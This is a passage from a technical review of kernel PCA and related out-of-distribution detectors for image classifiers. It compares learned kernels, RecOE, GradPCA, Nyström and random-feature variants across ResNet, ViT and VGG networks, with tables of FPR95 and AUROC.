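In an appendix to their longer paper, Fang and colleagues describe three attempts to learn the kernel. All three use activations from the standard ResNet-50 and leave the network unchanged.

One attempt uses kernel alignment to select random Fourier features. A kernel is well aligned with the class labels if pairs of images from the same class have high kernel values and mixed pairs have low ones. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the product yᵢyⱼ is +1 for a pair from the same class and −1 for a mixed pair, so the alignment is

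Σᵢⱼ yᵢyⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

If the kernel gives each random function φₙ a weight qₙ, this sum becomes

Σₙ qₙ (Σᵢ yᵢφₙ(zᵢ))².

Each function now has its own score. Suppose four images have labels +1, +1, −1 and −1. A function with values 1, 1, −1 and −1 on them scores 16, and one with values 1, −1, 1 and −1 scores 0. Maximising the sum alone would put all the weight on the best function, so a constraint keeps the weights fairly close to uniform. Fang and colleagues extended the method to 1,000 classes and solved the problem on a random 10% of the training activations, which left 1,961 functions.

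Another way to learn the Gaussian kernel's parameters is to fit a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the output at one point from known outputs at other points, giving most weight to points that have a high kernel value with it. Fang and colleagues fitted one to the class labels, using activations scaled to length one. They chose the parameters that maximise the evidence lower bound, which is the expected log-probability of the labels minus a penalty for moving far from the model's prior assumptions. A very large γ gives a low bound because one image's label no longer helps to predict another's, and a very small γ does so because it blurs the classes together. The method is called deep kernel learning because it normally trains a network along with the kernel, but here the network stays fixed.

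The remaining attempt is the small autoencoder described earlier, whose encoder and decoder have two layers each. Its reconstruction error serves as the OOD score.

The table gives averages over the four ImageNet OOD sets, in percent.

| Detector | Coordinates | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, hand-tuned (CoRP) | 4,096 | 48.60 | 87.53 |
| Random features, selected by alignment | 1,961 | 46.59 | 87.85 |
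| Random features, Gaussian-process kernel | 2,048 | 42.36 | 89.84 |
| Nyström, hand-tuned | 2,048 | 38.15 | 91.02 |
| Nyström, Gaussian-process kernel | 2,048 | 32.34 | 92.51 |
| Shallow autoencoder | 2,048 | 60.18 | 82.79 |

Alignment mainly makes the detector smaller. Its two-point improvement in FPR95 could partly be due to chance in the random draw, since Fang and colleagues report only one result per method. The Gaussian process lowers FPR95 by about six points with either feature map.

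### Why class labels may help

Labels reveal the scale at which activations form groups. In the earlier example, with squared distances of 4 within a class, 100 between classes and 25 to an unfamiliar input, the median rule gave the unfamiliar input a kernel value of 0.88, close to the same-class value of 0.98. If we instead choose the γ that maximises the gap between same-class and different-class kernel values,

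exp(−4γ) − exp(−100γ),

we get γ = 0.034. The same-class value is then 0.87 and the unfamiliar input's is 0.43, a much clearer difference, although the choice used no unfamiliar data.

This works only if unfamiliar inputs lie further from a class than its own members do. A more flexible kernel learned from labels could respond only to the directions in which the classes differ. It could then predict every label correctly but miss an input that is unusual in some other direction. A Gaussian kernel with a single γ avoids this because it treats all directions equally.

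The autoencoder is trained without labels, and its reconstruction objective may not be the only reason for its weak result. It appears to work on raw activations, so short vectors can have small errors, as in ordinary PCA. Its code also has 2,048 numbers, as many as the activations, so it doesn't have to compress them. A network that copied its input would have zero error on every image, including out-of-distribution ones. An autoencoder with a smaller code and scaled activations would be a fairer test of the objective.

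### What did the Gaussian process learn?

If γ is the only parameter of the Gaussian kernel that affects the ranking, learning can only pick a different γ, which someone tuning by hand could also have tried. The six-point gain would then mean that the hand-tuned value was well short of the best. That would be encouraging, because learning from labels would have found a better γ than a search that may have used the test sets. But the learned kernel may have had more parameters, such as a separate bandwidth for each activation, or the share of variance kept may have changed too. Fang and colleagues don't report the learned parameters, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

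The experiment also compares the Nyström map with random features using the same learned kernel. With 2,048 coordinates each, the Nyström map's FPR95 is still ten points lower. A difference in γ therefore seems unlikely to explain its advantage, provided that the code for random features interprets γ correctly.

### Training the network as well

A detector can also learn by changing the activations. *Unsupervised Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection using Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine* (Tonin, Patrinos, Pandey and colleagues, 2021) does this without class labels or outliers. A restricted kernel machine expresses a kernel method as an energy that links each mapped input to a set of hidden variables. The training objective adds this energy to an autoencoder's reconstruction loss. It also keeps the columns of the matrix linking the inputs to the hidden variables orthonormal, which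 places the matrix on the Stiefel manifold. On standard datasets, the detector did better than existing energy-based detectors and deep generative models. So an objective based on familiar data alone can be useful, at least when the network trains with it.

RecOE, the method of Shen and colleagues that fits one flat subspace to the training data and another to example outliers, adds an explicit reward for separation. It builds on outlier exposure, which fine-tunes a classifier to give nearly uniform class probabilities on a set of outliers. Let E_in be the squared reconstruction error of an input's scaled activations with the training data's subspace and mean, and E_aux the error with those of the outliers. The score is

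S(x) = E_aux(x) − E_in(x),

so an input with E_in = 0.1 and E_aux = 0.6 scores 0.5 and looks familiar. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus three terms:

- The fitting term adds up E_in over training images and E_aux over outliers.
- The separation term adds up max(0, m − E_aux) over training images and max(0, m − E_in) over outliers, where m is a chosen margin.
- The overlap term penalises directions that the two subspaces share.

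The separation term is supposed to stop pushing once an error reaches the margin. But a scaled activation vector has length one and the mean cannot be longer than that, so no squared error can exceed 4. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues set m to 5, which means that the margin never takes effect. The fitting and separation terms then add up to a constant plus

Σ_outliers S(x) − Σ_training S(x).

On ImageNet, training directly raises the detection score of familiar images and lowers that of outliers. On CIFAR-10, errors can reach the margin m, which is 0.5.

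An ablation on CIFAR-10 supports the idea that fitting is not enough. Without the separation term, the subspaces still fitted the two kinds of data and the network could still adapt, but FPR95 rose from 4.36% for the full method to 29.19%. Removing the fitting term instead raised it to 14.89%, and removing the overlap term raised it to 4.77%.

### Results with example outliers

For ImageNet-1K, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for four epochs, using ImageNet-21K as the source of outliers and 512 directions in each subspace. The table compares their FPR95 with the values Fang and colleagues published for hand-tuned kernels.

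| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRP | 50.07 | 62.56 | 72.76 | 9.02 | 48.60 |
| Nyström, low-energy landmarks | 38.61 | 43.47 | 57.35 | 13.16 | 38.15 |
| RecOE | 7.85 | 30.67 | 51.69 | 55.08 | 36.32 |

RecOE is much better than CoRP on plants and scenes but accepts more than half of the texture images, about six times as many as CoRP does. Its average has a standard deviation of 2.04 points over three training runs.

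Shen and colleagues also report an FPR95 of 41.18% on "near-OoD" data, but this is the average of the results on SUN and Places, not on harder sets such as SSB-hard and NINCO. Because so many Places images contain familiar objects, RecOE probably achieves its FPR95 of 51.69% on Places partly by rejecting some of those images.

Most of the benefit seems to come from letting the network adapt. Training only the two subspaces, with the network frozen, gives an FPR95 of 46.78%, about ten points worse than with fine-tuning. Training and testing with only the in-distribution subspace gives 38.18%, so the second subspace improves FPR95 by less than the standard deviation between runs. Shen and colleagues also start with half the directions and add the rest in stages, which lowers FPR95 from 38.46% to 36.32%, a difference close to the variation between runs.

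Fine-tuning takes about ten times as long per epoch as training the subspaces alone (4,351 seconds against 449).

### What the outliers assume

Training on example outliers assumes that they resemble the unfamiliar inputs the detector will be given. ImageNet-21K contains many kinds of plants, which may help explain the low FPR95 on iNaturalist. Close-up textures probably resemble neither the training images nor most of the outliers.

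RecOE's score could make such inputs harder to detect, because an input far from both subspaces has two large errors that cancel. If a typical familiar image has a score of 0.5 and a typical outlier −0.5, an input with both errors at 0.9 scores 0, halfway between them. The reconstruction error from the in-distribution subspace alone would mark it as highly unusual. Testing that error separately on Textures would show whether cancellation is the problem.

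The benefit also depends on which outliers are available. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE was no longer clearly better than ordinary outlier exposure. Its FPR95 was lower, which is better (63.57% against 69.17%), but its AUROC was also lower, which is worse (80.78% against 85.78%).

Outliers close to the familiar data can be more informative. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) introduced DivOE, which alters some outlier images to make them harder for the network to recognise as outliers. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the FPR95 of outlier exposure from 27.67% to 24.80%. But altering every outlier could make detection worse, which suggests that training needs varied outliers as well as difficult ones.

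### Is RecOE better than kernel PCA?

The ImageNet comparison by Shen and colleagues mixes results from different set-ups. It lists average FPR95s of 58.40% for CoP and 48.60% for CoRP, the same averages that Fang and colleagues published for the standard PyTorch ResNet-50, although the figures for individual OOD sets differ by up to 0.16 points. But its figures for maximum softmax probability (75.23%) and energy (71.44%) match those in the DivOE paper. On Fang and colleagues' network, maximum softmax probability has an FPR95 of 66.95% and energy 58.41%. CoRP therefore appears to lead energy by 23 points in the table instead of 10.

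The listed classification accuracy also doesn't match PyTorch's standard ResNet-50. The table gives 68.72% for all the detectors that leave the network unchanged, including CoP and CoRP, but the standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, as do the networks that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned. The DivOE experiments may have used the same weights but prepared the images differently, which fine-tuning could correct for.

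RecOE starts from the standard PyTorch weights, so it can reasonably be compared with the results of Fang and colleagues. The table leaves out their detector with low-energy Nyström landmarks, although two of RecOE's authors, Fang and Tao, helped to develop it. That detector's FPR95 is only 1.83 points higher than RecOE's, and its AUROC is almost the same (91.02% against 91.06%). With the kernel learned by the Gaussian process, the Nyström detector beats RecOE on both measures, with an FPR95 of 32.34% and an AUROC of 92.51%, and it does so without using outliers or changing the network.

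This comparison may favor kernel PCA, because Shen and colleagues chose their settings on validation data, while Fang and colleagues may have tuned theirs on the test sets. On CIFAR-10, RecOE's lead is much larger. When Shen and colleagues ran both detectors on a WideResNet, CoRP had an FPR95 of 31.82% and RecOE had 4.36%. Outliers and fine-tuning clearly help there, but on ImageNet a learned kernel on fixed activations seems to do at least as well.

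### Deriving the kernel from the network's gradients

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, object that earlier work applied "generic or ad hoc kernels" to activations. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which comes from the trained network itself. For a network with a single output f, it is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each of the network's parameters. A small training step that raises the output at x′ moves the parameters along ∇f(x′), and this changes the output at x in proportion to k(x, x′). Two inputs therefore count as similar if training on one affects the network's output for the other.

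Ordinary PCA on activations is a special case of kernel PCA with a gradient kernel. If f is one class's logit, then f(x) = w·z + b, where w is that class's weights in the final layer, and the gradient with respect to w is the activation vector z. If we use only this gradient, the kernel is the plain inner product of activations. Gradients with respect to earlier layers also depend on how the network computed z.

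Modern networks have too many parameters for a gradient covariance matrix, and their training sets have too many images for a full Gram matrix. GradPCA gets around this by relying on NTK alignment, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to have similar gradients for images of the same class and weakly related ones for different classes. It averages the gradients within each class and applies the Gram-matrix method to the class means, so 1,000 classes need only a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. By default, it keeps enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance. The score is the length of a new input's centred gradient after projection onto the subspace spanned by these components, divided by its length before projection. This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace. Seleznova and colleagues chose it because Guan and colleagues had found angles more informative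 than unnormalized reconstruction errors.

Their theory gives a condition under which an input is certain to be OOD. If the mapped training distribution occupies only part of the space, an input whose mapped vector has a component outside that part cannot come from the distribution, as long as the map is continuous at that input. The condition can miss OOD inputs, because their mapped vectors may still lie inside that part. It is also of little use for CoRP, whose 4,096 random functions probably vary in every direction over 1.28 million images. CoRP relies on directions in which in-distribution data vary little, so it provides evidence that an input is OOD but cannot prove it.

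For gradients, the guarantee depends on how closely the data fit into one dimension per class. Let λ be the smallest variance along any of those dimensions, and ε the error in the estimated covariance matrix. An input is certain to be OOD if its squared cosine, computed without centring, is below 1 − 2ε/(λ − ε). This bound is 0.78 when ε is a tenth of λ, but it is negative when ε is above a third of λ, so no input can then be certified as OOD.

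Seleznova and colleagues compared GradPCA directly with CoRP. The figures are averages in percent.

| Network and familiar data | CoRP, FPR95 | GradPCA, FPR95 | CoRP, AUROC | GradPCA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, CIFAR-100 | 23.12 | 27.87 | 95.38 | 94.01 |
| ResNetV2-101, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ImageNet-1K | 56.07 | 66.22 | 78.77 | 82.10 |
| ResNetV2-50, trained only on ImageNet-1K | 60.11 | 36.62 | 78.65 | 90.22 |

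GradPCA is far better on the last network and slightly worse on the CIFAR-100 one. On the ResNetV2-101, CoRP has the better FPR95 and GradPCA has the better AUROC. Gradient-based detectors can also be inconsistent across networks. GradOrth, an earlier detector that projects gradients onto a subspace, has an FPR95 of 34.97% on the ResNetV2-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K and 95.88% on the pretrained ResNetV2-101.

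GradPCA needs class labels to compute the class means, and it applies only to classifiers. It also needs more memory than CoRP. If the chosen layer has a million parameters, 1,000 class means take about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, whereas CoRP on ResNet-50 needs 93 MiB.

GradPCA also leaves some choices to the user. A classifier has one output per class, so the user must first combine them into a single f, for example by taking the largest logit or the average. They must also choose which layers' gradients to include, and Seleznova and colleagues found that the best set of parameters varies between networks.

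## How well does the method hold up on other networks, shifts and tasks?

The results most favourable to kernel PCA come from its designers, and most of them use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K or a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier independently compared it with 21 other detectors on 320 networks. It did best on vision transformers tested with moderately unfamiliar images, but other detectors did better on convolutional networks.

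### An independent comparison

Of the 320 networks, 280 are VGG-13 convolutional networks, each trained from scratch in one of three ways. The other 40 are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. The ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. The familiar datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which has the CIFAR-100 images but 20 broad labels instead of 100 narrow ones.

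The distances that sort the OOD sets into near, mid and far come from CLIP, so the groups depend on the familiar data.

| Familiar data | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three CIFAR datasets | Other CIFAR images, TinyImageNet | iSUN, two versions of LSUN, SVHN | Places365, Textures |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, iSUN, two versions of LSUN | Places365, Textures | SVHN |

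Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison includes kernel PCA with the cosine-Gaussian kernel and a Nyström map built from 2,000 to 5,000 low-energy landmarks. They tuned the bandwidth, the number of landmarks and the number of components without any OOD data, choosing the settings whose scores best separated the classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes on held-out familiar images. Their results therefore avoid the bias that tuning on the test sets may have introduced into Fang and colleagues' results. However, they only tried keeping up to 99% of the variance, and Fang and colleagues found that the Nyström map needed more than that on ImageNet.

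The comparison uses Guan and colleagues' corrected form of ordinary PCA, which divides the reconstruction error by the length of the activation vector. Ordinary and kernel PCA therefore both account for differences in length, so any gap in their performance should come mostly from the Gaussian kernel and its landmarks.

The main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and failures as the threshold loosens. For example, if one of four inputs is OOD and has the second-highest score, the shares are 0, 25%, 25% and 25%, which average 19%. If it has the lowest score, the average is 6%, so lower is better. The comparison leaves out misclassified familiar images, so the only failures are OOD inputs. For a given network and OOD set, AUGRC then depends only on how the OOD inputs rank, and it puts detectors in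 the same order as AUROC.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the detectors in each test and look for a top group, whose members are statistically indistinguishable from the winner and from each other. They do not adjust for the large number of pairwise tests. An adjustment could add detectors to a reported top group but not remove any, so a detector's absence from a group is weaker evidence than its presence. The groups also don't show how large a lead is.

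### Where kernel PCA leads

The table lists the detectors that appear most often in the top groups.

| Distance | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | Mixed, including PCA error, ViM, NNGuide and Mahalanobis++ |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA, for three of the four familiar datasets |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM, ViM's residual alone, pNML |

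CTM is the largest cosine between the activation vector and any class's weights in the final layer. fDBD averages the distances from the activation vector to the decision boundaries and divides the average by the vector's distance from the training mean. pNML estimates how much refitting the final layer to the new input, with each possible label in turn, would change the prediction.

On the ViTs, ordinary PCA is in some of the top groups for near OOD, while kernel PCA leads for mid OOD. A Gaussian kernel is therefore not always better than a flat subspace when both discount length. The strongest scores for far OOD, ViM and its residual, also measure distance from a flat subspace.

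Kernel PCA's success on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SuperCIFAR-100, three of the four datasets, is also less broad because their tests overlap. CIFAR-100 and SuperCIFAR-100 contain the same images, and all three datasets have the same four mid OOD sets. One of those sets is the resized version of LSUN, whose artefacts make detection trivial.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also repeated the analysis with OpenOOD's two groups, near and far. For the ViTs trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary PCA and pNML were now the best far detectors, and kernel PCA was not among them. For CIFAR-100, kernel PCA tied with seven others. They conclude that a two-way split hides detectors that are best at intermediate distances. But the repeated analysis also dropped iSUN and both versions of LSUN, leaving SVHN, Textures and Places365 as the far sets. Kernel PCA's earlier lead may therefore depend on the dropped scene images.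 The Gaussian kernel also helped greatly on iSUN when Fang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18. Separate rankings for SVHN and the scene sets would show whether the lead depends on scenes.

An alternative to the Gaussian kernel for rejecting mixtures of classes may be to fit a separate flat subspace to each class and measure the error from the subspace of the predicted class. This did better than ordinary PCA in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on ViTs. It needs class labels but has no bandwidth to choose.

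### Why the ranking depends on the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the ranking to neural collapse, a pattern that often develops late in a classifier's training. Each class's activations bunch tightly around their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and each class's final-layer weights align with its mean.

To measure how closely the class weights match the class means, they put the weights of all classes into one matrix and the centred class means into another, and scale each matrix to total length one. The squared distance between the two is 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine between them. For VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 the squared distance is 0.03, so c is 0.98 and the weights almost match the means. For the ViTs it is 1.27, so c is only 0.37.

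This helps to explain why CTM does well on VGG-13. When weights and means coincide, the final layer's weights describe where familiar activations lie, so an activation's cosine with those weights is a good test of familiarity. On the ViTs, the weights describe the training activations much less well, so a subspace fitted to the activations can improve detection more. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that pretraining also matters. A ViT that has learned 1,000 ImageNet classes keeps directions for many things outside the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and an unfamiliar image can activate those directions.

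Across network configurations, differences in collapse correlate with differences in detector ranking, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70. This does not show that collapse causes the differences in ranking, because the ViTs also differ from VGG-13 in architecture and pretraining. Training one architecture to several degrees of collapse would be a better test.

If collapse determines which detectors work, measuring it on the training data could guide the choice of detector without OOD examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this with eight measures of collapse. They fitted a model on the VGG-13 networks and used it to shortlist detectors for each of 56 ResNet-18 networks. They compared the best detector on each shortlist with the best of all 22. The average shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than for CTM, the strongest single detector. A shortlist has an advantage over a single detector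 because it contains about eight detectors and only the best one counts. But random shortlists of the same size did worse, so the measurements contain useful information.

The measurements did not help on other kinds of network. For fine-tuned ViTs and for 47 ImageNet networks, random shortlists of detectors did about as well as the predicted ones. The measurements therefore cannot yet be used to tell whether kernel PCA suits a particular transformer, although the choice would matter most for kernel PCA on transformers. On the ImageNet networks, Mahalanobis++ came first most often, in 34% of tests.

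### Near and far OOD on ImageNet

Shen and colleagues report separate far and near results for CoRP on ImageNet-1K, shown here in percent beside those for Mahalanobis++.

| Measure | CoRP | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95, far | 29.66 | 27.93 |
| FPR95, near | 67.85 | 71.16 |
| AUROC, far | 93.75 | 94.78 |
| AUROC, near | 81.33 | 81.51 |

CoRP seems to accept more than twice as many near OOD images as far ones, but the near sets are just SUN and Places, as with RecOE. CoRP's figures are within 0.2 points of averages of the results that Fang and colleagues published for the usual four sets. Many Places images contain ImageNet objects, so a detector should accept some of the images counted in the 67.85%.

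The comparison on small images gives better evidence on near OOD, because its near sets for the three CIFAR datasets show single objects much like the training images. Kernel PCA was not among the leading detectors there on either kind of network.

Mahalanobis++ and CoRP are close on ImageNet, with CoRP ahead on FPR95 for near-OOD data and slightly behind on the other three measures. Mahalanobis++ is far ahead on CIFAR-10, where Shen and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 19.56% for Mahalanobis++, 31.82% for CoRP and 40.22% for CoP with a WideResNet. CoRP beat the energy score by only one point. The comparison shares two authors with the CoRP paper, so it is unlikely to be biased against CoRP.

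### A vision transformer trained on ImageNet

Fang and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data. The energy score, which needs neither a kernel nor a stored subspace, did at least as well as either version of kernel PCA.

| Detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Random Fourier features (CoRP) | 51.25 |
| Nyström, low-energy landmarks | 41.92 |
| Energy | 40.97 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 40.28 |
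| Both versions of kernel PCA combined | 32.20 |

CoRP loses to energy by ten points on the ViT, after beating it by ten on ResNet-50. One reason may be that scaling activations to unit length helps less on a transformer. Most of kernel PCA's improvement on ResNet-50 came from removing differences in length, but a ViT usually ends with a normalisation layer that already makes the lengths similar.

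The bandwidth may also need to change. The squared distance between two scaled vectors is at most 2 with ReLU units, but transformer activations can be negative, which raises the limit to 4. With γ = 2, the smallest possible kernel value falls from 0.018 to 0.0003. A γ that suits ResNet-50 could therefore make the kernel too narrow for a ViT.

The combined detector's FPR95 is almost ten points lower than the Nyström version's. If both maps closely approximated the same Gaussian kernel, the two detectors would make nearly the same errors and combining them would help little. The improvement is more evidence that the choice of map changes the detector.

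However, the combined detector's AUROC is only 88.59%. On ResNet-50, the Nyström detector with a learned kernel has almost the same FPR95 (32.34%) but an AUROC of 92.51%. The combined detector separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs less well over the full range of thresholds, so its FPR95 overstates how well it works at other thresholds.

### Which layer to use

On ResNet-50, the detector works best with activations from the last layer before the classifier. Fang and colleagues found that the Nyström version's average FPR95 falls from 80.48% with activations from the network's first main block to 38.15% with those from the last.

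Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and simple patterns, which photographs of plants and scenes share with ImageNet. Later layers respond to combinations that help tell the classes apart, so familiar images form clearer groups there. Early layers might still show a change in lighting or camera more clearly than the last block does, but the four OOD sets differ from ImageNet mainly in what they depict.

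The bandwidth could also contribute to the gap. If scaled activations from the first block lie very close together, a γ tuned for the last block would make nearly all their kernel values close to one. A fair comparison requires tuning γ separately for each block.

### Combining kernel PCA with ReAct

The best published results come from combining the reconstruction error with ReAct, which caps every activation at a fixed value before the network computes its logits. With a cap of 3, for example, activations of 1, 2 and 30 become 1, 2 and 3. The cap limits the effect of very large activations. Unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few of these, which lead to large logits and a misleadingly high energy score.

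On the standard ResNet-50, adding the reconstruction error lowers ReAct's FPR95 from 31.43% to 17.68% with CoRP and 15.26% with the Nyström version. The length-corrected PCA error of Guan and colleagues gives 18.66%, so most of the gain is possible without a Gaussian kernel.

The figure of 15.26% also depends on a network that suits ReAct, so it may be hard to reproduce on other networks. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) used ReAct to predict which noisy images a ResNet-50 trained with a different recipe would misclassify. ReAct's AUROC was 24%, far worse than chance, while the energy score without clipping reached 81%. This is a different task from OOD detection, but the result means it is not safe to assume that a cap that works on one ResNet-50 will work on another.

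### Predicting a classifier's own mistakes

An unusual activation vector might also be a sign that the classifier is about to make a mistake. Shin and Kim tested this with kernel PCA on four ImageNet networks. Their 77 test conditions are 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths each, natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers (ImageNet-A), and drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R). All the images belong to ImageNet classes, so every prediction is either correct or wrong, and AUROC here is the probability that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one.

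Each reconstruction error was combined with maximum softmax probability by converting both to percentiles and taking a weighted sum of their logarithms. The table gives average AUROC in percent. DINOv2 is a ViT whose features were learned without labels, and Swin-B is another kind of transformer.

| Network | Softmax | CoP | CoRP | Softmax with CoP | Softmax with CoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37 | 69.45 | 71.58 | 84.92 | 83.05 |
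| ResNet-50 | 83.89 | 67.94 | 68.33 | 83.85 | 81.24 |
| Swin-B | 82.98 | 72.65 | 75.45 | 83.33 | 82.75 |
| DINOv2 | 85.19 | 70.86 | 73.97 | 85.53 | 84.86 |

Reconstruction error contains some information about the network's mistakes, and it compares well with some other detectors built for OOD inputs. On ViT-B/16, nearest-neighbour distance scores 49.39%, about the same as guessing, and ViM scores 70.69%. But kernel PCA is far weaker than softmax probability on every network, and adding it to softmax made the result worse in six of eight cases. The other two cases, both with CoP, improved by about a third of a point.

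One reason is that many misclassified inputs have normal-looking activations. If a network mistakes a husky for a wolf, the husky's activations may lie among those of the training wolves. A subspace fitted to all the training data then reconstructs them well, whichever kernel it uses. Softmax probability can still help detect the mistake, because the logit for husky may be almost as high as the one for wolf.

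The weights also matter. Shin and Kim chose the weight of each score on clean validation images. Giving softmax all the weight would have reproduced the softmax column, so a combined result below it means that the weight chosen on clean images did not suit the altered ones. The fitting data may have contributed to this mismatch. Shin and Kim fitted kernel PCA to correctly classified validation images, about 42,000 at most for ViT-B/16, rather than to the million or more training images. Images used for fitting have artificially small errors, so if some of them also helped to set the weight, reconstruction error would have looked more reliable than it was. This would affect CoRP most, since its 4,096 coordinates leave more room for overfitting, and CoRP does give the worse combined results on all four networks. Shin and Kim describe their protocol as out-of-sample, which would prevent this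 problem if it covers the subspace as well as the weight.

They also tried multiplying softmax probability by one minus the error, as Fang and colleagues do with other scores, and AUROC fell by 5.6 to 10.6 points. This is weak evidence against the original rule, because they replaced the error with its percentile among familiar images, which gives it much more influence. For example, a correct prediction might have a probability of 0.95 and an error of 0.3, at the 90th percentile, while a wrong one has a probability of 0.50 and an error of 0.2, at the 20th. The products are 0.67 and 0.40 with the errors themselves, but 0.10 and 0.40 with percentiles, which makes the wrong prediction look more reliable.

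Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, takes the part of an image's activation vector outside a PCA subspace and measures its distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class. Combined with softmax, it improves AUROC on all four networks, but by at most 0.8 points. Replacing its ordinary PCA with CoP changes the result by at most 0.07 points. Comparing an image with its predicted class seems to matter more for predicting mistakes than the choice between ordinary PCA and CoP.

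### Beyond image classifiers

*SLE-FNO* (2026) uses the kernel PCA detector with Fourier neural operators, networks that learn to map one physical field to another, such as the present state of a fluid to a later one. This tests the method on activations only if the detector takes the operator's hidden values. If it takes the input fields instead, the test would be closer to Hoffmann's original work on raw data.

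The change of task also removes the energy score, because an operator that predicts a field has no classes and therefore no logits. The detector can then no longer use the score to choose landmarks or combine it with the reconstruction error. Random Fourier features and uniformly chosen landmarks would still work, but on ResNet-50 they did about ten points worse than low-energy landmarks.

The evidence for OOD detection from activations comes from image models. An image classifier produces one activation vector per image, but a language model produces one for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. Before choosing a kernel, one would have to decide whether to score the last token, an average or each token separately, because each choice gives a different distribution of vector lengths and distances. One would also have to decide what counts as unfamiliar, which is less clear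 when the training data include a large share of all public text.
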